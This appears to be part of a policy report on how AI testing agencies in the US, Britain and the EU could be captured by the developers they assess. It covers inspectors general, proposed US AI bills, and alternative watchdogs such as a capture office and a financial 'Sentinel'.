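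An agency that tests models needs access to them, and CAISI gets it through agreements with developers. Access that testers use only to examine a developer's model is less risky than computing credits that also support the agency's other research. Suppose an agency needs $2 million of computing a year and a developer donates $600,000 of it. The developer could then cut the agency's capacity by 30 per cent, without making a threat, by declining to renew the gift.

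An IG could ask the agency to keep a register of everything it receives from firms it assesses. For each item, the register should record the estimated purchase price, who requested it, when it ends and what work would stop without it. The IG can then compare the renewal dates with the dates of ratings. The IG should also read the agreements, because a clause letting the developer approve publications could matter more than the value of the credits.

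### What to ask before accepting a $1 offer

Suppose a developer offers an AI testing agency its assistant for 5,000 users at $1 for the first year. After that it charges $30 per user each month:

5,000 × $30 × 12 = $1.8 million a year.

Over three years the agency would pay $3,600,001, an average of $20 per user per month. A competitor that charged $18 from the start would cost $3.24 million, or about $360,000 less. But the competitor would cost $1.08 million more in the first year, which would tempt a manager with an annual budget to take the $1 offer.

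Leaving after that year would also cost the agency money. If each user needs four hours to move files and learn a new tool, and an hour of their time costs $60, switching would cost $1.2 million. Moving to the $18 competitor would save $720,000 a year, so the agency would need 20 months to recover the cost. An auditor who looked only at payments would miss the $1.2 million because it would never appear on an invoice.

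An auditor who sees the offer before anyone signs it should ask:

- **Who needs it?** If 1,500 people have a use for the assistant, the agency should start with 1,500. At the later price they would cost $540,000 a year.
- **What happens in month 13?** The contract should state the price and any limit on increases. Access should end unless someone with the budget decides to renew it.
- **Did the agency compare the full cost?** A $1 order is too small to need competition by itself, so the agency should compare offers as if it were spending $3.6 million.
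- **Can it leave?** Staff should be able to export their files and instructions in a form that other products can use, and the agency should try this during the first year.
- **Do the terms restrict testing?** Commercial licences can forbid users to attack a product or publish test results, and this agency has to do both.
- **Who decides about renewal?** The people who rate the developer's models should have no part in it, and the people who manage the contract should not see draft ratings.

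An IG should put these questions to the agency but leave the negotiating to the agency's managers. The agency should also check whether its rating and contract renewal dates fall close together. If the developer's next model is due for a rating in month 11 and the contract is due for renewal in month 12, managers will be deciding whether to keep the assistant while testers are deciding what to say about the developer. Moving the renewal decision to month 8 would avoid this overlap at no cost.

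## AI agencies: what they depend on and who can investigate them

A testing agency can turn down an AI assistant offered for $1, but it needs the developers' models to do its job. The developer usually decides when testers see a model, which version they get and how much they learn about how the company built it. CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the EU AI Office have very different legal powers, but all of them need developers' cooperation.

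### What the three bodies can do

CAISI was created in 2023, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. IAPP's *A view from DC* called CAISI the government's "voluntary testing ground". No statute lets it demand access to a model or stop a release.

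Its practical position was stronger by December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force had also given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads that task force.

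A developer that refuses CAISI access may therefore have to deal with the White House. This gives CAISI more leverage, but it's a poor basis for an audit. An IG can check whether an agency asked for everything a statute requires developers to hand over, but has much less to compare officials' decisions with when they negotiate access case by case.

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it has relied on agreements with developers, which have not always worked. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted reports that the institute had failed to get access to some models before release, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused. In 2025 TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

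The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act doesn't generally require the Office's approval before a provider releases a model, and it leaves most of the testing to providers. The Office reads their reports and decides whether to look further, so it still depends on the companies to describe their own risks.

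Having the legal right to test a model is only part of what testers need:

| What testers need | Why it matters | How a developer could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | They can still influence the release | Send the model a few days before launch |
| The right version | Results for an older or more restricted model may not apply to the one on sale | Keep changing the model during the test |
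| A version with its safeguards removed | It shows what the model could do if someone got past them | Offer only the public version |
| Technical information | Training details and internal test results show where to look | Supply a summary |
| Computing | Long tests of AI agents need many runs | Cap the number of requests to its servers |

Each of these limits can have a good reason. An unrestricted model is dangerous if it leaks, and companies improve their models until the last moment. An investigator would look for limits that only one developer got, or that testers accepted without asking why.

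### How dependence could soften findings

An agency that relies on voluntary access to models has a reason to keep developers happy. If its evaluators want to publish a harsh result for a company's model in June, and the agency hopes to get access to that company's next model in September, a manager at the agency could suggest softer wording even if the company has made no threat. Before testing starts, staff may also leave a test out of their plan because they expect the developer to refuse it.

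The developer also has something to lose by refusing access. Government testers know about threats that companies can't study on their own, especially in biology and cyberattacks, and shutting them out may make the developer look as if it has something to hide. So voluntary access doesn't always lead to leniency. The risk of leniency is greatest when the agency has few other sources of influence and the company is confident that refusing would do it little harm.

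CAISI also has a duty to help the industry. In June 2025, the Commerce Department told it to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in an American model, it may give foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model. The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of duties when it sold drilling rights and inspected the rigs.

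That conflict would be easiest to see in what the agency publishes. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The findings may well be right, and CAISI's predecessor also published tests of American models with the British institute in late 2024. But an agency with a duty to promote American AI has a reason to publicise foreign flaws and keep domestic ones private. An IG could list every test since 2024 and compare how often the agency published results for American and foreign models, and how serious the unpublished flaws were in each group. The most likely innocent explanation for a difference is that anyone could download DeepSeek's models, while American developers shared theirs in confidence.

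Short deadlines have a similar effect even when nobody favours a company. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up routine tests, but it helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for.

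The agency's own capacity matters as much as the developer's timetable. In a critique of a plan that OpenAI had put forward, Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that any requirement to test models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A simple invented case shows how this could happen even to an agency that seems to have enough people. Say five developers each release four models a year, and each test takes six evaluators three weeks, or 18 weeks of one person's work. The year's 20 tests need

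20 × 18 = 360 evaluator-weeks.

An agency with 12 evaluators who each work 45 weeks a year has 540 evaluator-weeks, 50% more than it needs. But developers watch each other's launches closely, so releases often bunch together. If three companies release models in the same month, testing them takes 54 evaluator-weeks and the agency has only 48. It then has to shorten a test, delay a release or let a model through untested.

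If managers shorten every company's tests in busy months, the cause is staffing, but if they do it mostly for the company that complains most, an IG should find out why.

### Documented influence and suspicion

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is the best-known early study of capture in AI policy. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems governments pay attention to, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, nine their control of information, and seven cultural capture through status, which Kwak described in banking.

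This is a useful list of places to look, but it isn't evidence of how much influence companies have. The numbers are counts of experts who raised a concern, and people who worry about corporate influence may be more willing to be interviewed about it. The study is also mostly about lawmaking, whereas an IG at a testing agency would be more concerned with ratings and publication. The study suggests that much of the influence wouldn't appear in the agency's files, because agenda-setting and academic funding happen elsewhere.

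More specific evidence came in 2023, when TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. The paper argued that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and the draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat them that way. OpenAI may have influenced that draft, though other companies wanted the same thing. It did not dictate the final Act of 2024, which put new duties on general-purpose models.

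In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl examined how the AI Office organised the drafting of its code of practice for these models. They found that model providers got their own workshops with the experts writing the code, while civil society groups had fewer chances to take part. They also objected that consultants helping to run the process had commercial ties to providers. The unequal access is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish, because the providers would have to follow the code and knew most about whether it was workable. An investigator would look for that effect in the experts' successive drafts and in any reasons they gave for removing a requirement.

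American companies have also tried to write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the leading bill in Congress and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. The draft shows that Anthropic tried to influence the law but not that it succeeded, and the bills that followed in December were stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, and one of the December bills would put government evaluators there. A company's support for a rule is, by itself, little evidence that the rule is weak.

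#### Rules that keep out small developers

The opposite worry is that large developers will welcome strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. This is close to Stigler's argument about airlines. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI "openly advocated for the licensing of powerful frontier models" in 2023. Critics saw this as an incumbent trying to keep out new competitors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told senators that the rules should not burden small companies.

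The main American bill tries to meet this worry by covering companies based on how much they spend on AI. Its sponsors say, in a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, that this lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill could still hinder a fast-growing competitor just as it crosses the spending threshold, though by then the company would have spent billions of dollars.

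Complaints on behalf of small developers can also serve large ones. In 2023 the French start-up Mistral and its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in it, campaigned against strict EU rules for its kind of model, arguing that the rules would hold back European companies. In February 2024, soon after negotiators had settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included an investment. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether the lobbying had been on behalf of a small company or a very large one. The partnership doesn't prove that the earlier argument was insincere.

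An IG could test for exclusion by comparing how the agency treats newcomers and established developers. If newcomers wait longer for a test slot, answer more questions about models of similar capability or learn later about a new method, the agency may be protecting established developers, or it may just know their systems better.

### Who may investigate each body

| Body | Who may investigate it | What they can examine | Main limit |
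|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department's IG | The department's records, and company documents under subpoena | No authority over the White House |
| AI Security Institute | National Audit Office (NAO) | The department's records and whether it spends money well | May not question the merits of policy objectives |
| AI Security Institute | House of Commons committees | Evidence from ministers, officials and companies | Depend mostly on cooperation |
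| EU AI Office | European Ombudsman | Complaints of poor administration, and the Commission's files on them | Cannot force the Commission to act |
| EU AI Office | European Court of Auditors | Spending and performance | Tends to follow the money |
| EU AI Office | European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) | Fraud, corruption and serious misconduct by EU staff | Needs a suspicion of wrongdoing |

The Commerce IG has the widest legal access of these. But the IG also oversees the census, the weather service, the patent office and export controls, and much of the IG's recent work on CAISI's parent agency has concerned subsidies for chip factories. CAISI spends very little by comparison, so an IG who sets priorities by spending will review it late. The IG's office appears not to have published any review of how CAISI deals with developers, and Trump's proposed budget cut would make one less likely.

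The office has some of the technical skill it would need. In 2022 it reported that its testers had taken control of important Census Bureau systems in a simulated cyberattack. People with those skills could read the logs from a test of an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and work out whether the evaluators had run it properly. The office would need outside experts to judge a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

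The bigger problem is CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House. If an adviser there asks CAISI to hold back a finding, the Commerce IG can find CAISI's copy of the message and interview the staff who received it, but can't require the White House to explain. The intelligence agencies have an IG whose remit covers the Director of National Intelligence's programmes, but it's unclear how far this extends to Clayton's work as head of a White House task force.

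In Britain the NAO decides for itself what to examine, and ministers cannot direct its head, who is an officer of the House of Commons. It could examine whether the institute had spent its money well, kept good records and followed its own procedures. The law bars it from questioning policy objectives, so it could not examine whether ministers should rely on voluntary testing. It also has no general right to see the files of a developer that has only lent the institute a model.

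MPs on a committee can ask the question that auditors can't, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did when it raised the refusals of access. A committee can summon witnesses and publish their answers, but it has few staff and can't easily tell whether an official has left out an awkward test result. It works best when somebody has already found the problem or a National Audit Office report has supplied the facts.

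The EU divides an IG's job among three bodies. A campaign group that thinks the AI Office gave developers unfair access can complain to the Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's documents and recommend a change. The Ombudsman can also start an inquiry without a complaint. Of the three bodies, the Ombudsman is probably the most useful for investigating capture, since unequal access and missing records are poor administration even if nobody gained from them.

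The Court of Auditors' May 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambitions dealt with investment and coordination, and the AI Office was only just starting work at the time. Auditors who look for large sums have little reason to examine a regulator with a small budget, even if its powers are large. OLAF, which is administratively part of the Commission but investigates independently, can investigate an official who leaks test plans to a provider or hides a job offer. It has little to examine if officials trust a provider too much but break no rule.

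### The American bills

Congress has been considering a regulator with real powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have since published a discussion draft. None of these proposals was law as of 4 December 2026.

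#### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It sorts developers by size. A "very large" developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Such a developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body, to assess whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough.

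The process would run as follows:

1. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
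4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

Sending the report to both at once is a good safeguard because the developer can't quietly negotiate the final wording after seeing it, but it doesn't stop the two from discussing drafts.

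The text does less to protect the regulator itself from capture:

| Safeguard | What the July text provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Nothing new, but the Commerce IG would cover the Under Secretary's office | Any duty to review the office regularly |
| Records of contacts with developers | None | A log of meetings and calls |
| Conflict rules for the regulator's staff | None beyond general federal law | A waiting period before joining a developer |
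| Whistleblower protection | A confidential way for developers and the public to report safety incidents | A ban on punishing employees who use it |
| Checks on private verifiers | Licences, conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding, revocation, and a yearly GAO report on their independence | A regulator's choice of verifier, or a limit on how long one may serve a developer |

The lack of whistleblower protection could matter a great deal. Hashim and Irwin reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, one of whom believed it was for "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. That is one side of a dispute, but a verifier's employee who thought a report had been softened would also face the risk of being dismissed. The July bill also aimed to replace parts of state laws such as California's SB 53, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's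 *Section-by-Section Summary*. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and it's debatable whether that protection would have survived the bill.

Three other provisions could make leniency hard to detect. One is the verifier's standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but most of the evidence about them will come from the company that hopes to sell the model, and a generous estimate could offset a large risk. An IG would struggle to show that anyone had applied the standard too leniently.

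The Under Secretary could also raise the spending and computing thresholds, but not lower them. If cheaper methods let a smaller company build an equally dangerous model, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to extend the law to that model. But developers could lobby for higher thresholds at the review held every two years.

The third weakness is that the text requires no written explanation if a verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary does nothing. By contrast, the Secretary must give written reasons for a final emergency order, publish the order and tell Congress within three days. Doing nothing is the decision a captured official would be most likely to make. Adding one sentence that requires the Secretary to answer each referral in writing and copy the answer to the IG would create a record of that decision.

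The bill's one unusual protection against capture is that state attorneys general could request the verifiers' reports and sue developers themselves. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said a similar arrangement in the June draft meant that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause a state's case, which could resume only if the federal suit were dismissed without a binding result. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a stricter state case.

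#### Private verifiers or government evaluators

The three December proposals would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues report. They differ most in who examines the models:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
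| Control over release | Government may block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block them |
| Who could investigate the regulator | Commerce IG | Commerce IG | Commerce IG |
| Where capture is most likely | The choice and supervision of verifiers | Approvals, and delays for competitors | Friendships between evaluators and the staff they work beside |

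The last two rows follow from the bills' design. Whatever else the bills provide, the IG would automatically cover a Commerce regulator, and the regulator's employees would be subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws and could complain to the IG in confidence. Those general laws don't require a log of contacts with developers or protect a private verifier's employees.

The argument for private verifiers is that the science of testing AI is immature. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet", and that people will have to invent them quickly and keep rebuilding them. Competing private bodies can pay more than the government and try different methods. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government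 assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

The small number of developers is a serious weakness of the private model. If five very large developers paid a verifier equally, each would supply 20 per cent of the verifier's income from this work. Washington Mutual supplied a smaller share of its regulator's income, and that still worried Senate investigators. A verifier with only one such client could hardly afford to lose it.

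The July FRONTIER text bars developers and the auditors who check compliance with their safety plans from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. For the more important verifiers, it leaves the details to the Under Secretary's regulations. It also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person or a victim's family could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

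Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. A verifier could also lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers an incentive to report problems, but only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke a licence when very few verifiers exist. The regulator could become as dependent on its verifiers as the FAA was on Boeing's engineers.

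An IG could review how the regulator licensed and supervised verifiers, and could subpoena a verifier's documents. A good test would be for a second verifier to repeat a sample of assessments without seeing the original results. The July bill would let the Under Secretary order these repeat assessments, and the IG could ask why if no Under Secretary ever did.

An IG could more easily investigate evaluators stationed inside the companies, because they would work for the government. They would see more than visitors do, including how the company uses a model before releasing it. The danger is that they would defer to the company, as Beim and Segarra described at the New York Fed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power stations, limits how long each may stay at one site. An AI regulator could do the same, but with five companies it would soon have no new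 place to send each evaluator.

If a company insists, for security, that government evaluators work only on its computers, the company will hold the best record of what they found and which concerns they dropped. The IG would then need a subpoena to get the government's own working papers. To avoid this, evaluators could keep a dated summary of every finding on a government system and leave only the sensitive technical details on the company's computers.

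The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Until then CAISI, or whatever replaces it, would keep depending on voluntary access and White House pressure.

### What the watchdogs could find and what they would miss

A watchdog with access to the files could find an evaluator's undisclosed shares, a rating that changed after a phone call, or a test slot that went to a favoured company. In the United States, the Commerce IG could look for all three. In Europe, OLAF would look at the shares and the Ombudsman at the test slots, and neither would necessarily see how the two were connected.

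Favours done before a test are harder to detect. Suppose a developer informally tells an evaluator that its model handles biology questions poorly, and the evaluator drops the biology tests to save time. The published report would be accurate about everything it covered. An IG might notice the gap by comparing the test plans for several developers, or by asking evaluators which tests they had wanted to run but didn't. In a small agency, though, it would be hard to keep the evaluators' answers anonymous.

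These watchdogs would mostly miss pressure from outside the agency. They could not trace a developer's conversation with a president's adviser or a legislator unless somebody at the agency had written down the result. If all the agency's experts learned their methods at the same few companies, they might also find no disagreement in its files. A review by specialists who have never worked for a developer could reveal a blind spot those experts share, but such specialists are rare.

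Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. Agencies have to keep some test questions from developers, and a detailed report on a weapons test could help an attacker. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. The July FRONTIER bill would go further. It would exempt from freedom-of-information requests everything that verifiers and developers gave the Under Secretary under the bill's verification rules, leaving the public with copies that the developer had redacted.

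The Commerce IG could still see the records under that exemption. But the exemption would make the IG one of the few people who could notice that something was wrong, and the IG can't publish the secret parts either. An IG without staff who hold the right security clearances might not notice the problem at all.

An IG can still publish a good deal without revealing secrets. Each year the office could report how many tests the agency planned and completed, how many days each developer allowed for testing, how often developers asked for changes to a finding, and how often the agency agreed. If the agency agreed to nine out of ten requests from one company but only two out of ten from the others, readers would know which files Congress should ask to see.

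Two governments that test the same model can also check each other's results. If Britain's institute found a serious weakness and CAISI reported none, the difference would need explaining, even if the two had tested different versions. The Commerce IG can't demand British records, and the NAO can't demand American ones. But each testing agency usually keeps copies of what the other has sent it, and auditors in its own country can read those copies, subject to any secrecy rules attached to them.

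## Other bodies that could look for capture

Bagley credited IGs with exposing several of the most egregious cases of capture, but he wanted a different body to take the lead in looking for it. Others have proposed alternatives, and Australia and Britain have set up bodies that do part of the job.

### What IGs do well and badly

Bagley valued IGs for their independence, their access to records and staff, and their inside knowledge, which helps them recognize a normal decision. Their independence and access looked more secure in 2010 than they do now, after the dismissals of 2025 and the Homeland Security IG's struggle for access.

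IGs mostly react to complaints and failures. Their main job is to find fraud, waste and abuse, which is easier than working out whether an industry has changed what an agency does. Each IG also watches a single agency, so it has little reason to ask how companies pressure the elected officials who control the agency.

Bagley drew on Paul Light's 1993 book *Monitoring Government*, which described IGs as "instruments of retrospective, or backward-looking, compliance". In Light's account, they checked whether officials had followed the rules but did little to help agencies build the capacity to do better. An IG who works this way will catch an inspector who accepts a fishing trip, but may never ask why the agency has only half the inspectors it needs.

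IGs have since done a good deal of work that doesn't fit that description. The health department's IG examined how the FDA reached its decisions on drugs, and the Fed's IG asked bank supervisors whether they felt free to speak up. Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's IG, give examples from outside regulation. In 2023 Chicago's IG examined the city's work with people living in homeless encampments. The IG's staff read cleaning schedules, interviewed residents and made unannounced visits. They found that the programme largely worked. The Postal Service's IG found that at least 97 per cent of election and political mail was on time during a four-month test.

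IGs can judge performance, but they have little encouragement to do it. Most of their big reviews of regulators followed a bank failure, a crash or a disputed drug, so they were as backward-looking as Light said. Eichenthal and colleagues think IGs' work has changed little in fifty years. CIGIE highlighted $71.1 billion in "monetary accomplishments" in its report for 2024, and none of its annual awards is for finding a programme that works. IGs mostly choose their own audits, so they could change this without a new law.

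They would also need a standard to judge by. A 2011 Senate bill would have had IGs oversee agencies' reviews of old rules that burden small businesses, and an agency that failed to do its reviews could have lost 1 per cent of its salary budget. Copeland (2011) pointed out in *Regulatory Reform Legislation in the 112th Congress* that the bill gave IGs no criteria for deciding whether an agency had carried out a review "appropriately".

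### GAO and its client

GAO can follow a problem across departments, and Bagley respected its work. But he objected that it usually acts at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be helping the industry. It also works for Congress, which can remove its head, so it may be reluctant to examine companies' influence over legislators.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Bagley considers captured, illustrates the difficulty. GAO reported in 1997 that the commission's data were too poor for detailed analysis of hazards. In 2009, GAO found that the commission had potentially effective powers over imported products but too few resources to use them. Congress sets the commission's budget, so to explain the shortage GAO would have had to investigate Congress, its own client.

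Bagley's objection is a little too strong. GAO's head has some protection because he or she serves a single 15-year term. The senior member of a committee's minority party can also request a review, so a chairman who is friendly with an industry can't keep GAO from reviewing it.

### Bagley's capture office

Bagley proposed an office in the executive branch that would look for capture in every federal regulator. It would employ experienced investigators, regulatory specialists and lawyers, and borrow staff from the agencies to learn how each one worked. It would work closely with IGs, especially when it suspected that a company had corrupted an individual official.

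He wanted the office in the White House, probably within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The press would find a scathing White House report hard to ignore. The President could also act on it without waiting for Congress, by pressing an agency's leaders, making them disclose their contacts with industry or reorganising the agency. The Justice Department was a worse choice because it defends agencies in court, and a report on capture could help their opponents. An office in Congress would have GAO's problem, and a new independent agency might be too obscure to be noticed.

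Publicity might not be enough. Bagley told the Senate that after a disaster or a damning IG report, the government too often makes only superficial fixes once the anger fades. He suggested that Congress require its committees to hold a public hearing on each of the office's reports and, if that failed, let the office's proposals take effect automatically unless Congress objected. He modeled the second idea on a commission that Congress had just created to limit Medicare spending, but no President ever appointed its members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

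Bagley answered four objections to the office.

An office that exists to find capture might see it where there is none, and officials might then stop talking to companies whose information they need. Bagley replied that specialists would have a good sense of what counts as capture. That may be optimistic, because an office that must justify its budget has a reason to produce cases, as the SEC's Fort Worth lawyers did when they chased "stats".

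People also disagree about what "capture" means. In 1986 Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, two former heads of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that public-interest groups capture agencies and make them regulate too much. Bagley thinks they misunderstood the theory. But an office that looks for capture, if run by people who agreed with DeMuth and Ginsburg, could accuse a strict regulator of being captured by a group such as the Sierra Club.

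Bagley thought the office itself was unlikely to be captured because it would watch regulators of thousands of different companies, so no single industry could dominate it. It would also have only one task, so an industry would have no conflicting duty to exploit. His argument is convincing for any one industry, but less so for demands that most businesses share, such as lighter enforcement in general.

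**Cost.** The office would need many specialists, and its inquiries would take up officials' time. Bagley considered the expense a trivial share of the federal budget. The Interior IG's long investigation of the oil royalty programme cost millions of dollars, while Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund billions. The office would pay for itself if it prevented even one such failure, though prevention would be hard to prove.

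A President could stop an inquiry into an agency that was helping his supporters. Bagley answered that it mattered little where Congress put the office, because a hostile administration would ignore its advice anyway.

Events since 2025 support only part of that answer. In February 2025 the IG of the US Agency for International Development reported on the harm from a freeze on the agency's funds and mass dismissals of its staff. Trump dismissed him a day later. Working outside the White House didn't save the IG's job or persuade the President, but the report was already public, and Congress, journalists and voters could use it. An office inside OMB might never have been able to publish such a report. That autumn, OMB temporarily closed CIGIE by withholding its funding.

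Bagley's answer also leaves out the possibility that a President might use the office instead of ignoring it. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. A White House office that could accuse them of capture would give him a respectable reason to dismiss those who resisted him. This is a strong argument for putting the office outside the White House, even if fewer people would read its reports.

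### Senator Whitehouse's bills

Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democratic senator who chaired the 2010 hearing at which Bagley testified, tried to create such an office by law. He introduced two bills on 7 July 2011. In his speech that day, he complained that the official report on the Gulf oil spill never mentioned "regulatory capture" (Congressional Record, *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 2011).

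The Regulatory Capture Prevention Act would have set up an Office of Regulatory Integrity within OMB. The President would have appointed its head with the Senate's consent. The office could have read agencies' records, issued subpoenas and taken sworn testimony, which most IGs cannot compel from people outside government. It would have published a report every year.

Its remit was very broad. It covered enforcement priorities that were not reasonably designed to achieve a programme's goals, which is a useful description of soft enforcement. It also covered influence that was "inimical to the public interest" or led to "a loss of confidence in the regulatory process", but Copeland noted that the bill defined neither phrase. He added that the bill appeared to give the President new authority to investigate independent regulators.

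The second bill would have made agencies list everyone who commented on a new rule, say whether each represented an economic interest, and record whether the comments had changed the rule. The list would have given investigators a starting point. Copeland doubted that agencies could always tell whom a commenter represented or what effect the comments had.

In *Federal Regulation*, Whitehouse (2011) told a Senate committee that people had known about capture for a century but "we have never yet done anything specific to prevent it". Congress passed neither bill. In *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Whitehouse and Leach (2013) called the idea "an inspector general for regulatory capture". They admitted that congressional committees tend to look only at regulators in their own field, and usually after a disaster.

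By 2016 Whitehouse had asked OMB officials to give the job to an executive office without waiting for a law, as he wrote in The Regulatory Review's *How Government Can Root Out Regulatory Capture*. He expected the interests that benefit from capture to block any legislation. But a later President could have closed an office created without a law, just as a Secretary of Agriculture abolished his department's first IG.

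### A Sentinel for finance

In *The Governance of Financial Regulation*, the economist Ross Levine (2010) proposed a body called the Sentinel that would judge policy rather than conduct. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) proposed it again in their book *Guardians of Finance*.

Levine gives the example of a Fed decision that broke no rule. In 1996 the Fed let banks hold less capital against their loans if they bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A bank with $10 billion of commercial loans could cut the capital it held against them from about $800 million to less than $200 million. By 2007 the insurer American International Group had about $500 billion of exposure to these and related contracts, and about $100 billion of capital to cover all its business. Levine argues that by then the Fed knew of the dangers and had the power to change its policy, but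 chose not to. An IG who checked only for compliance could have found that every bank and examiner had obeyed the rules.

The Sentinel could demand any information from regulators and financial companies. It would publish this information, possibly after a delay, and report to the President and Congress every year. It could not change rules or give orders.

The President would appoint its senior members for long, staggered terms, with the Senate's consent. They would earn market salaries and could not work in the financial industry for at least five years after leaving, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* (2012).

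Levine thought the Sentinel could speak more freely than a regulator. A regulator that approved a practice has to admit a mistake before stopping the practice, and regulators avoid criticising one another for fear of a turf war.

Gill Marcus, then governor of South Africa's central bank, found Levine's account of the failures compelling, but disagreed in *Comments by Gill Marcus* (2010) that adding layers to the regulatory system was the answer. Croaking Cassandra's *Discussion note thoughts prompted by Levine et al's Guardians of Finance* (2015) suggested that the Sentinel might have had no influence before the crisis, and that people might have admitted only afterwards that it had been right. The note added that more publicly funded scrutiny of government agencies might still be needed.

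That doubt is serious because, by Levine's own evidence, regulators had the information and did nothing. The Sentinel, which the United States has never created, would help only if Congress or the public were more willing to act than the regulators. Publication is also risky in banking, where news of a weakness can start a run. Delaying publication long enough to be safe might make the information too old to be useful.

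### Public advocates

The law professor Rachel Barkow, whose 2010 article on designing agencies to resist capture prompted Bagley's, discussed public advocates, who argue the public's side before an agency decides. Many American states have one for electricity customers. When an electricity company asks to raise its prices, the advocate can hire experts, challenge the company's figures and appeal the decision.

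An advocate deals directly with the imbalance Olson described between companies and consumers, and lets someone other than the agency's staff check the industry's technical claims. Kwak also proposed an advocate, as a remedy for cultural capture.
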